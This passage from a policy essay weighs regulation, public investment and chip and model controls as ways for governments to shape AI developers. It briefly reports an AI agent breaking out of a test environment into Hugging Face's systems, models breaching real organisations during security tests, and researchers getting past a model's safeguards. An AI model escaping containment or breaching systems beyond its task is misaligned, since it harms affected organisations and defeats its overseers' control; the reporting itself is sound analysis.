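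Regulators already had plenty to investigate. In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured security tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". The August questions about security and monitoring cover the same kinds of failure, but questions alone do not make a developer contain its models better.

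The Commission also has to decide how much American anger it will accept. When it fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use the new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

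The evidence on Leicht's forecast that the EU would back down is mixed so far. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which suggests that it does make concessions. But it kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, and the Google decision shows that it will penalise an American company despite threats. Information requests burden developers too little to test his prediction. Soder and Prović (2025) warned in *From Code to Compliance*, a year before enforcement, that the Code's success would depend on political will and institutional capacity, and both remain in doubt.

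### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

Even determined enforcement would not affect the rest of the world if developers could limit their compliance to Europe. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, thinks they largely can. In an April 2026 article, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, he compares the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. To comply with that law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which they had no business case for running weaker systems elsewhere.

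A developer can offer the same AI model in every market while giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum documentation that local law requires. Keeping two tiers of paperwork costs little because the expensive part, the model, is already built. D in the inequality is therefore close to zero, so even a small saving outside Europe is enough for the developer to keep both tiers.

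Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could then influence developers' practice worldwide, but only if it spells out the requirements early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, reached a more hopeful conclusion. As Schwab and colleagues describe it, Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the whole model, not to the separate products that companies build with it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for its signatories. Supporters had predicted something similar when the Code came out. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would move frontier companies towards safer practices.

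The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the Code includes some measures that a developer can confine to Europe and some that it can't. A developer can report incidents only to the AI Office, but it can't protect a model's weights only in Europe, since a thief who copies them from a server in Texas gets the same model that European customers use. Evaluations fall in between. The developer can withhold the results from other governments, but if it learns that a model helps people make a pathogen, it also knows this about the version it sells in Brazil.

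Changes to a model's behaviour are harder to predict. A developer can offer a different version in Europe without training a second frontier model from scratch, which would be very expensive. It can adjust two copies of one trained model, or filter the answers that European users receive. This requires extra training, a second round of tests and the maintenance of two versions. A developer can also release a model in Europe months later or not at all. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strong for security and testing, but weaker for limits on what a finished model will do for its users.

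Christoph's worry about paperwork matters most for oversight. If a developer runs thorough tests and reports them only to Brussels, people elsewhere still benefit when it fixes any dangers it finds, but their governments cannot check whether the tests were any good. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes making the European documents so useful that developers send them everywhere. The AI Office would require a standard summary of each evaluation, listing the model version, the testers' access, their methods for drawing out dangerous behaviour, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the results met its own requirements without commissioning new tests.

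He had hoped for such a template before enforcement began. He saw several obstacles: evaluation methods change faster than formal standards do, few outside evaluators are qualified, and nobody has a system for using incident reports to improve the tests. His proposal would lower G rather than raise D. Developers could still treat Europe separately, but they would have less reason to.

### Few other governments have followed

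Other governments could strengthen the EU's position by adopting similar rules. The study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed check so far on whether they have. Five researchers searched official legal databases and government websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and kept 101 laws, bills, strategies and guidance documents that deal with general-purpose AI. They split these into individual provisions and recorded who bears each duty and whether it is legally binding. An AI model helped extract most of the records, and the researchers checked each against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

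The researchers also recorded an absence wherever a completed search found nothing, to distinguish gaps in the law from gaps in the research. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Of the provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law.

The EU accounts for 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil for 18. Brazil's include duties on its own courts and on people who distribute artificial campaign material. The United Kingdom has 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

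Rules on testing are even weaker, with only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification binding. The study's detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model, which conflicts with the study's headline claim that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. So either the EU alone has such a requirement, or the EU and South Korea both do. Outside the EU, the study found no binding duty in force for developers to report serious AI incidents. It did not cover the United States, where some state laws also bind developers.

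South Korea's law also covers fewer models than the EU's. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean class.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de jure Brussels effect likely for parts of the Act. They were partly right, since other jurisdictions have taken up the EU's idea of high-risk uses, but none in the sample has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place mandatory duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they didn't expect their country's bill to go further in its present form. One of them described it as closely modelled on the EU Act.

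The study is tilted towards the EU because its categories derive partly from the AI Act. It may also understate the force of rules that are not formally binding. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Neither problem would have caused the study to miss a large group of countries with testing duties like the EU's.

This leaves a potential source of influence largely unused. If Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada adopted the EU's duties, a developer that refused to comply would lose four markets instead of one. Developers would also have fewer customers for a less carefully tested version, so offering one version worldwide would cost them less. Both inequalities would shift in the regulators' favour. However, the countries would need to agree on which models the duties cover, and the gap between the European and Korean thresholds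 shows how easily similar laws can cover different models.

Iradukunda suggests an easier way for a country without such laws to contribute. It could keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the harms that the Code lists, and share it with the AI Office, which has the power to compel developers. A government in Nairobi without that power could then supply evidence, but it would still depend on officials in Brussels to act on it.

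## The case that public investment can buy influence

A company that fears a fine has reason to do only the minimum, and the regulator has to detect when it does less. Advocates of public investment think a government has more influence as an investor, supplier or customer. The developer then seeks government money, agrees to conditions in advance and must show it has met them before receiving the next payment. A government can do this without a new law or a large market.

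### What a government can ask for its money

Public money gives a state influence only where a developer can't easily get the same money elsewhere. Suppose a government offers an amount F, and the developer could replace a share r of it from private sources on similar terms. It will accept a condition that costs it c only if

c ≤ (1 − r) × F

In an invented example, a government offers C$1 billion to a company that could raise 95 percent of that sum privately. The company will accept conditions that cost it up to the remaining C$50 million. If the government instead offers C$100 million to a laboratory that could replace only 20 percent of the money, the laboratory will accept conditions that cost it up to C$80 million, so the smaller payment buys more influence.

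The state's share of a developer's funding is a rough guide to r, since a company can replace 2 percent of its budget more easily than half. The shares in the table are rough judgements, and a developer with no other funding offers would give way to the state at a smaller share.

| Payment | What the state can demand | Share that would make the demand credible |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Safety tests before each instalment, a board seat, a veto over some decisions | More than a third of the votes, which can block fundamental changes under Canada's federal company law, or a smaller stake with special rights |
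| Compute | Security standards, evaluation of models trained on the chips | Most of the chips for a training run |
| Purchasing | Test results, incident reports, limits on use | About 5 percent of revenue, the average for each of Anthropic's five largest customers |
| Research grants | The choice of problem, publication of results | More than half of the laboratory's budget |

### Canada's stake in Cohere

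Canada has made one of the clearest attempts to buy into a developer. On 29 October 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, committed up to C$1.6 billion for shares in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
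- at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships and openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body.

Only the last promise concerns safety, and little in it is new. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports that an earlier partnership included research with the institute on practical risks and security safeguards. Cohere had also signed Canada's voluntary code on generative AI in September 2023, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute* (2024). The new promise sets no test that a model must pass and gives the institute no power to delay a release. Western Standard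 puts funding for the institute at C$50 million, about 3% of the value of the planned stake in Cohere.

The stake is also fairly small. Cohere (2026) aims to raise up to C$7 billion in this round, led by the German retail group Schwarz, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. If the round reaches its target and Canada pays in full, the government will supply about 23 percent of the new money and own about 4.5 percent of the company. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the deal "gives us a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. But the published promises include no board seat or veto, and other shareholders can easily outvote a 4.5 percent holder.

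Canada's better tool is the payment schedule. The government will invest in stages through a state-owned company, and it can withhold money if Cohere misses its milestones. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that Solomon declined to disclose the terms but said that "jobs and revenue targets are key". A revenue target can work against safety, because if Cohere delayed a model for another month of testing, it would lose sales and might also miss the milestone for the next payment. Canada could reduce that pressure by making an independent evaluation one of the milestones, which would cost very little compared with the stake.

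The promise to stay in Canada may matter more for safety than it appears to, because it keeps Cohere within reach of any AI law that Canada passes later. Canada has not used that power yet. The federal budget of November 2026 proposes no replacement for the AI bill that lapsed in Parliament, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). When the government does draft such a law, the rules could reduce the value of its own shares.

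Reaction to the deal was mixed. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some industry experts questioned its opaque terms and whether governments should pick winners. The secrecy is also a safety problem, because outsiders can't check whether any unpublished milestones concern how Cohere tests its models.

Strict conditions on the C$1.6 billion would still have applied only to a company that outside estimates place below the frontier. The same amount would have bought less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic at its stock-market listing valuation of US$1.33 trillion.

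### Public money for compute

Canada helped pay for Cohere's computing before it bought shares in the company. The government agreed to contribute up to C$240 million, about a third of the cost, to a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure* lists a 24-year term ending in April 2049. The agreement's stated purpose is to help Cohere grow, expand its range of products and attract a data-centre company.

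CoreWeave, an American firm, builds and operates the facility in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is the anchor tenant, the main customer whose business supports the project, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Strategic Response Fund*. Canada's payment of a third of the cost could have supported serious demands about security or testing, but the stated purpose is growth and capacity. Canada doesn't run the machines, so to stop a dangerous training run it would need a right to do so in its contract with Cohere or a law that applied to CoreWeave's building.

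A separate fund helps smaller companies pay for computing. By May 2026 it had awarded C$66 million of its C$300 million to 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI to transform industries* (2026) lists the selection criteria as technical feasibility, commercial potential, risk level and benefits to Canada. In such competitions, risk level usually means the risk that a project fails. Officials could easily add a safety criterion, but the recipients mostly build products and are far too small to train frontier models.

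Canada's plans for larger data centres give the government more room to set conditions. Under the 2026 budget, it aims to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Gowling WLG. That capacity would cost about US$19 billion to build and equip, based on Epoch AI's figure of US$38 billion per gigawatt. The government intends to attract private money with backstops (promises to cover some losses) and offtake agreements (promises to buy capacity). A guarantee may cost the state nothing if enough customers turn up, but lenders may refuse to fund the project without it. The government has not yet announced who will get the capacity or on what terms, so it could require everyone who trains models there to meet a security standard.

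### Programmes for national models

In his November 2026 budget speech, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung proposed 4.7 trillion won (about US$3.5 billion) for frontier AI projects in 2027. Stan (2026), in *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*, reports that Lee wants the country to have its own model with world-leading performance and called the model a national strategic asset. He asked lawmakers to approve the budget by 2 December.

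Stan reports the aim as performance, with no safety condition attached. A government that pays for most of a model's development could set such a condition far more easily than a shareholder with 4.5 percent. South Korea also has an AI law with duties for the most powerful models. If the national model became powerful enough to be covered, the government would have to enforce the law against a project it had promoted as a strategic asset.

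The United Kingdom spreads its money more widely. Its Sovereign AI Fund, with up to £500 million set aside by the government, provides young British AI companies with investment and computing. Any terms it sets can bind only the companies that accept its money. Google bought DeepMind, the country's best-known AI developer, in 2014, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain. It recommends giving governments the power to block foreign purchases of important AI companies. That power would have done more to keep DeepMind British than a small shareholding.

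### Paying for safety research directly

Canada and Germany have also put public money into AI safety. In September 2026 they committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026), a non-profit laboratory in Montréal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG. Seven months earlier, the two governments' joint declaration had named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

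LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals of its own and to answer questions from evidence, with reasoning that people can follow. Frontier developers, by contrast, increasingly build agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. LawZero expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for existing frontier models. In principle, it could check an action an agent was about to take and block it if harm seemed too likely. The public money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and a computing facility in Canada.

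This grant needs no separate safety condition because safety research is its purpose. Canada and Germany also supply enough of the money to have real influence. LawZero had raised a little over US$35 million in the months after its launch in June 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. At C$1.40 to the US dollar, that is C$49 million, about a sixth of the new commitment. Unless private donors have given much more since, LawZero will depend mainly on the two governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Government pressure may now be harder to avoid.

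Canada and Germany can pay for a guardrail, but they can't make OpenAI install it. Developers may adopt it anyway if it is cheap and works well. But if it slows their agents down or blocks profitable work, they have a reason to leave it out unless a law or an important customer requires it. Governments could apply some of that pressure as customers by refusing to buy agents that lack an independent guardrail.

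### Does public money attract private money?

Governments often hope that their spending will bring in private investors. A Canadian-British programme for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, combines grants and computing with private venture capital. Canada joined it in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister, claimed that the C$240 million given to Cohere was "crowding in a multibillion-dollar private investment", according to Verdict. Crowding out is the opposite effect, where public money pays for something that private investors would have funded anyway.

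The size of a project doesn't show which of these happened. Cohere's C$725 million project needed C$485 million from other investors, or about C$2 for every public dollar. If those investors would have put in C$485 million without the grant, the grant attracted no private money. If they would have paid the full C$725 million, it replaced C$240 million of private money. It attracted C$485 million only if they would otherwise have invested nothing. Freeland's statement doesn't compare the project with what would have happened without the grant.

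*Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that public and private research money complement each other. Governments tend to fund early ideas, and companies turn them into products. US agencies paid for early AI experiments from the 1950s to the 1970s, including the first chatbot, decades before the field was profitable. CSIS also argues that companies underfund research whose benefits go largely to others, such as work on cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

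This argument rests on history and economic theory, and CSIS doesn't measure how much private money an additional public dollar attracts today. Its figures suggest that the recent boom in private investment didn't depend on a matching rise in public research. The US government spent about US$3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, less than the US$16 billion a national commission had recommended. Private investment in AI exceeded US$109 billion in 2024.

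The argument is much stronger for LawZero than for Cohere. Few investors will pay for a non-profit's safety research, so public money probably increases total funding for that research. Canada describes its stake in Cohere as a commercial investment. If the terms really are commercial, a private investor might have bought the same shares, and Canada had little room to demand anything a private investor would not.

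### An allied frontier model

In the most ambitious version of public investment, governments would develop frontier AI themselves. Leicht's proposal for a joint frontier model, which he explained to Reed in June 2026, would cost about US$500 billion over four years. European countries, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea could share the cost. The project would spend US$125 billion a year, roughly three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about US$100 billion for every six months of delay.

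Leicht reasons that every cheaper strategy depends on something a middle power doesn't control: the United States keeping its best models open to allies, companies slightly behind the frontier keeping up with it, or the country earning enough from using AI that it doesn't matter who builds it. A government can combine several of these strategies and probably do well enough. But if the frontier matters as much as some people expect, and Washington is as unpredictable as its restrictions on Fable 5 suggested, Leicht thinks only a model of their own would protect middle powers from being cut off.

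He also explains why it probably won't happen. A finance ministry would have to borrow for a speculative project with no clear customers. The project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, more than anyone can currently buy. Nvidia would welcome another large customer, but the US government would have to allow the export. It had just restricted Fable 5 because it feared what the model could do in cyberattacks, so it would have little reason to help other countries build an equivalent that it couldn't control.

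The project would also need American coding agents in its early stages, since engineers without them would work much more slowly than their rivals. Leicht suggests negotiating temporary access and using it to build a replacement quickly. Washington could withhold this access too, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence.

If the project succeeded, its members would decide how to test, secure and release a frontier model, which is more control than any minority stake offers. But Leicht proposes such a project to secure access, and it would add another competitor to the race. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a sixth team can raise the chance of disaster from 80 to 83 percent. A public project has no shareholders to satisfy and could choose to move more slowly, but that would be hard to sustain after spending US$500 billion to catch up.

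### Cheaper options for middle powers

Chatham House recommends practical steps for each of its four routes to sovereign AI. A country that specialises picks one or two parts of the supply chain and tries to become indispensable there, as the Netherlands is through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can then trade what it makes for long-term access to models. A country that aligns with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States, should get the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them. It should also keep enough experts at home to evaluate the foreign systems it uses.

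Countries that share sovereignty pool their money for data centres or models and adopt common purchasing standards. Chatham House compares the idea to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Countries that hedge, as Japan does, should set aside money to switch suppliers quickly and require their suppliers' systems to work together.

These options are mainly about access and independence, but they differ in how much they would help a government that wanted safer models. Sharing looks the most useful, because a developer would find it harder to refuse ten governments that require the same test before they buy than to refuse one. A government that hedges can threaten more believably to reject a model, since it can switch suppliers. Alignment makes a government less likely to reject one, and Chatham House warns that a junior partner may have to adopt the superpower's standards.

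Leicht and Ball want countries to focus on adopting frontier AI instead of building it. In the interview with Reed, Leicht describes a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply parts, advanced manufacturing and data centres. An AI system may design a new medicine, but someone still has to test it and build the factory to make it. Leicht worries that countries will neglect these strengths while they work on their own models or shut out American ones. He also wants more flexible labour markets, so that workers can move to tasks that AI does badly and their employers can keep up with competitors built around AI agents.

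On this view, Canada's C$1.6 billion might do more good if it helped Canadian companies use the best available models, whoever makes them. Only 19.2 percent of Canadian firms used AI in 2026, according to Gowling WLG, up from 6.1 percent in 2024. But adoption can also make users dependent on a supplier. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around one company's model can't easily reject the next version over a worrying test result. Adoption strengthens a government's position as a customer only if it keeps the ability to switch, as the hedging strategy recommends.

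### The government as a customer

Canada is already becoming such a customer. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to help build AI services for government use (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025), and it is now deploying the company's AI across the public service. A purchasing contract can require a supplier to share test results, report incidents or protect its models against theft. These terms bind the supplier without a vote in parliament, and the government can end the contract if the supplier breaches them.

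A government can also use its purchases to demand fewer safeguards, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a two-year agreement with the department worth up to US$200 million. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the two limits. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the next day, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

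The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The department held that the law determines what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI-enabled surveillance. If he was right, "any lawful use" would have allowed uses that legislators had never considered.

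The contract alone gave the department little leverage. It was worth at most US$100 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026. The designation was a much larger threat because it also affected other defence contractors. Even so, the dispute did not prevent Anthropic's record stock-market listing in November. Cohere sells mainly to governments and regulated industries, so it would find a similar demand from Ottawa much harder to refuse.

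## The case that control over chips and models outweighs spending

People who put control ahead of spending generalise from cases like the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic. They argue that a state gains most from being able to withhold something a developer can't replace. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two frontier models off the market within hours with a single letter.

### Why a hub gives a state power

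The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power weaponised interdependence in a 2019 article. They observed that global networks grow unevenly. Banks join the messaging system that other banks already use, so one hub, SWIFT, comes to carry most international payment messages. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the organisation that runs it and agencies that know how to use that authority.

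Farrell and Newman described two ways a state can use control over a network hub. It can cut an opponent off, which they called the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect. SWIFT has been used in both ways. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure, and American officials had used its records since 2001 to trace terrorist financing.

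Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply this account to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. Most customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer's home state can have the model switched off. The developer can also see how people use the model, which it could not do if they ran it on their own computers. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations.

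Chips and chipmaking equipment are chokepoints too. The United States controls them beyond its borders through the foreign direct product rule, which can require an American export licence for a chip made abroad with American technology. The table compares the three chokepoints, and its timings are rough judgements.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | How soon a refusal hurts | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
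| Chipmaking equipment | Suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Years, or sooner if they stop servicing machines | Chinese toolmakers |
| AI chips and their memory | American designers, with factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Months or years, since installed chips keep working | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, Chinese chips |
| Hosted models | The developer and its home state | Hours | Another developer's model, or one the user can download |

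### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The chip limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data with one another, so Nvidia designed chips with slower connections for the Chinese market.

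A year later BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or computing performance relative to a chip's area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the 2023 rules also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries. The rules covered more chipmaking equipment too, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

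Chinese companies could still rent chips they couldn't import. Before November 2026, exporting a chip required a licence if it was going to one of about 40 countries, or to a company with its headquarters in China. Malaysia was not one of those countries, so a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

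The Biden administration tried to close this gap with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies kept nearly free access to American chips, and countries under US arms embargoes got almost none. The remaining countries faced national limits on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in this middle group. A company there that met American conditions could obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country.

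Those conditions included security requirements for data centres, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It therefore came closer than earlier chip rules to using chip licences as a safety tool. A government that can require a data centre to secure its servers in return for chips could also ask for evaluations of the models trained there.

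A week after the framework appeared, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes the release as a blow to American confidence in keeping the lead. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

Trade politics can also weaken export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on certain US restricted-party lists. Two months later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A government that can trade away a chip control for tariff concessions could also trade away a safety condition attached to that control.

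The rule that repealed the framework took effect on 19 November 2026 and directly addresses renting. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on such a company's behalf.

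The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals the peak computing power of about 750 of them (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 750 chips would need almost thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese developer therefore can't train a frontier model within the limit at one site. But the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a developer might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites to run experiments or serve customers.

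The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre in Johor that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, and existing arrangements have 90 days to comply. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, now need licences for advanced chips generally, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless only preapproved companies are involved.

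The new power includes monitoring. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and it treats a data centre's refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. Washington could thus learn who rents large amounts of computing power in countries where it has no inspectors. It would need to know about a training run before it could inspect it, although this information wouldn't show whether the model is safe.

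### Do Chinese developers lack chips or money?

China is the main test of whether these controls matter more than spending. If its developers fall behind because they can't get chips, licensing will have slowed them in a way no American subsidy could. The controls will have mattered less if the developers fall behind because investors won't fund them.

The amount of compute a developer can obtain is roughly

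C = min(F / p, Q)

A company's computing power is limited by both its funding and the number of chips anyone will sell or rent to it. At US$40,000 per installed chip, a company with US$2 billion could buy 50,000. If it can find only 20,000, it has US$1.2 billion left over, and a further billion from the state would buy it no more compute. A start-up with US$400 million can afford only 10,000 chips, so the same shortage doesn't affect it, and more money would help. Controls also raise the price of chips, because a company pays extra to smuggle them or rent them through intermediaries.

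Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) consider limited access to advanced compute the most significant constraint on Chinese developers. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, they write that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion active parameters, the learned numbers that a model applies to each piece of text. He said Chinese developers were stuck in the tens of billions because they lacked compute. He also blamed the same shortage for China's gaps in talent and applications, since researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments.

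Liang's remark isn't conclusive, because a shortage of either chips or money can leave a developer short of compute. The evidence on chip supply is more direct. Rhodium estimates that Chinese factories could make enough processors in 2027 for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips under its most pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million under its most optimistic. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 percent of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes the rest. US controls bar sales of this memory to China, and the leading Chinese memory maker has yet to prove that it can produce it in large quantities.

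Estimates of China's present output are lower still. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favours chip controls, cites a calculation that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Huawei's leading system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, but Rhodium finds that China has enough cheap electricity to run it, so power is not the obstacle.

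The big Chinese technology companies have money to spend. Alibaba's capital spending reached 67.7 billion yuan (about US$10 billion) in the quarter to June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), and Tencent's rose 176 percent in a year to 52.8 billion yuan. This growth suggests that they can still find equipment to buy, though the chip shortage limits them. They still spend far less than their American rivals. Rhodium puts the American lead in data-centre spending at ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023. The controls may cause part of that gap, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them.

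Start-ups have a harder time raising funds. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), reported in November that Chinese developers face a "far more unforgiving financial landscape" than Anthropic. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and earn little directly from them. But ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a state that prioritizes funding for early-stage AI companies, and investors who bid up valuations faster than revenues grow.

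Chips are therefore probably the tighter limit for Alibaba and Tencent, while a start-up may run out of money first. The November rule will provide a better test. If Chinese developers with plenty of cash slow down after losing access to the chips they rent abroad, the chip shortage was limiting them.

Chinese models have not fallen far behind the frontier despite a shortage of chips. On an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, they have trailed the best American models by three to fourteen months since 2023. Goujon and colleagues conclude that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in capability even as the gap in infrastructure widened. They credit more efficient designs, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They expected China to match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months.

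Even a longer American lead would not automatically make AI safer. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Suppose two American teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a Chinese team has 0.7. If chip controls cut the Chinese team's capability to 0.4, the winner's lead stays at 0.1 and the chance of disaster stays at 90 percent. The controls would help more if Washington also made both American teams slow down, because the Chinese team would then be less able to overtake them.

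### The order of June 2026

Chip controls work slowly and mostly affect foreign developers. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic affected a domestic developer at once.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

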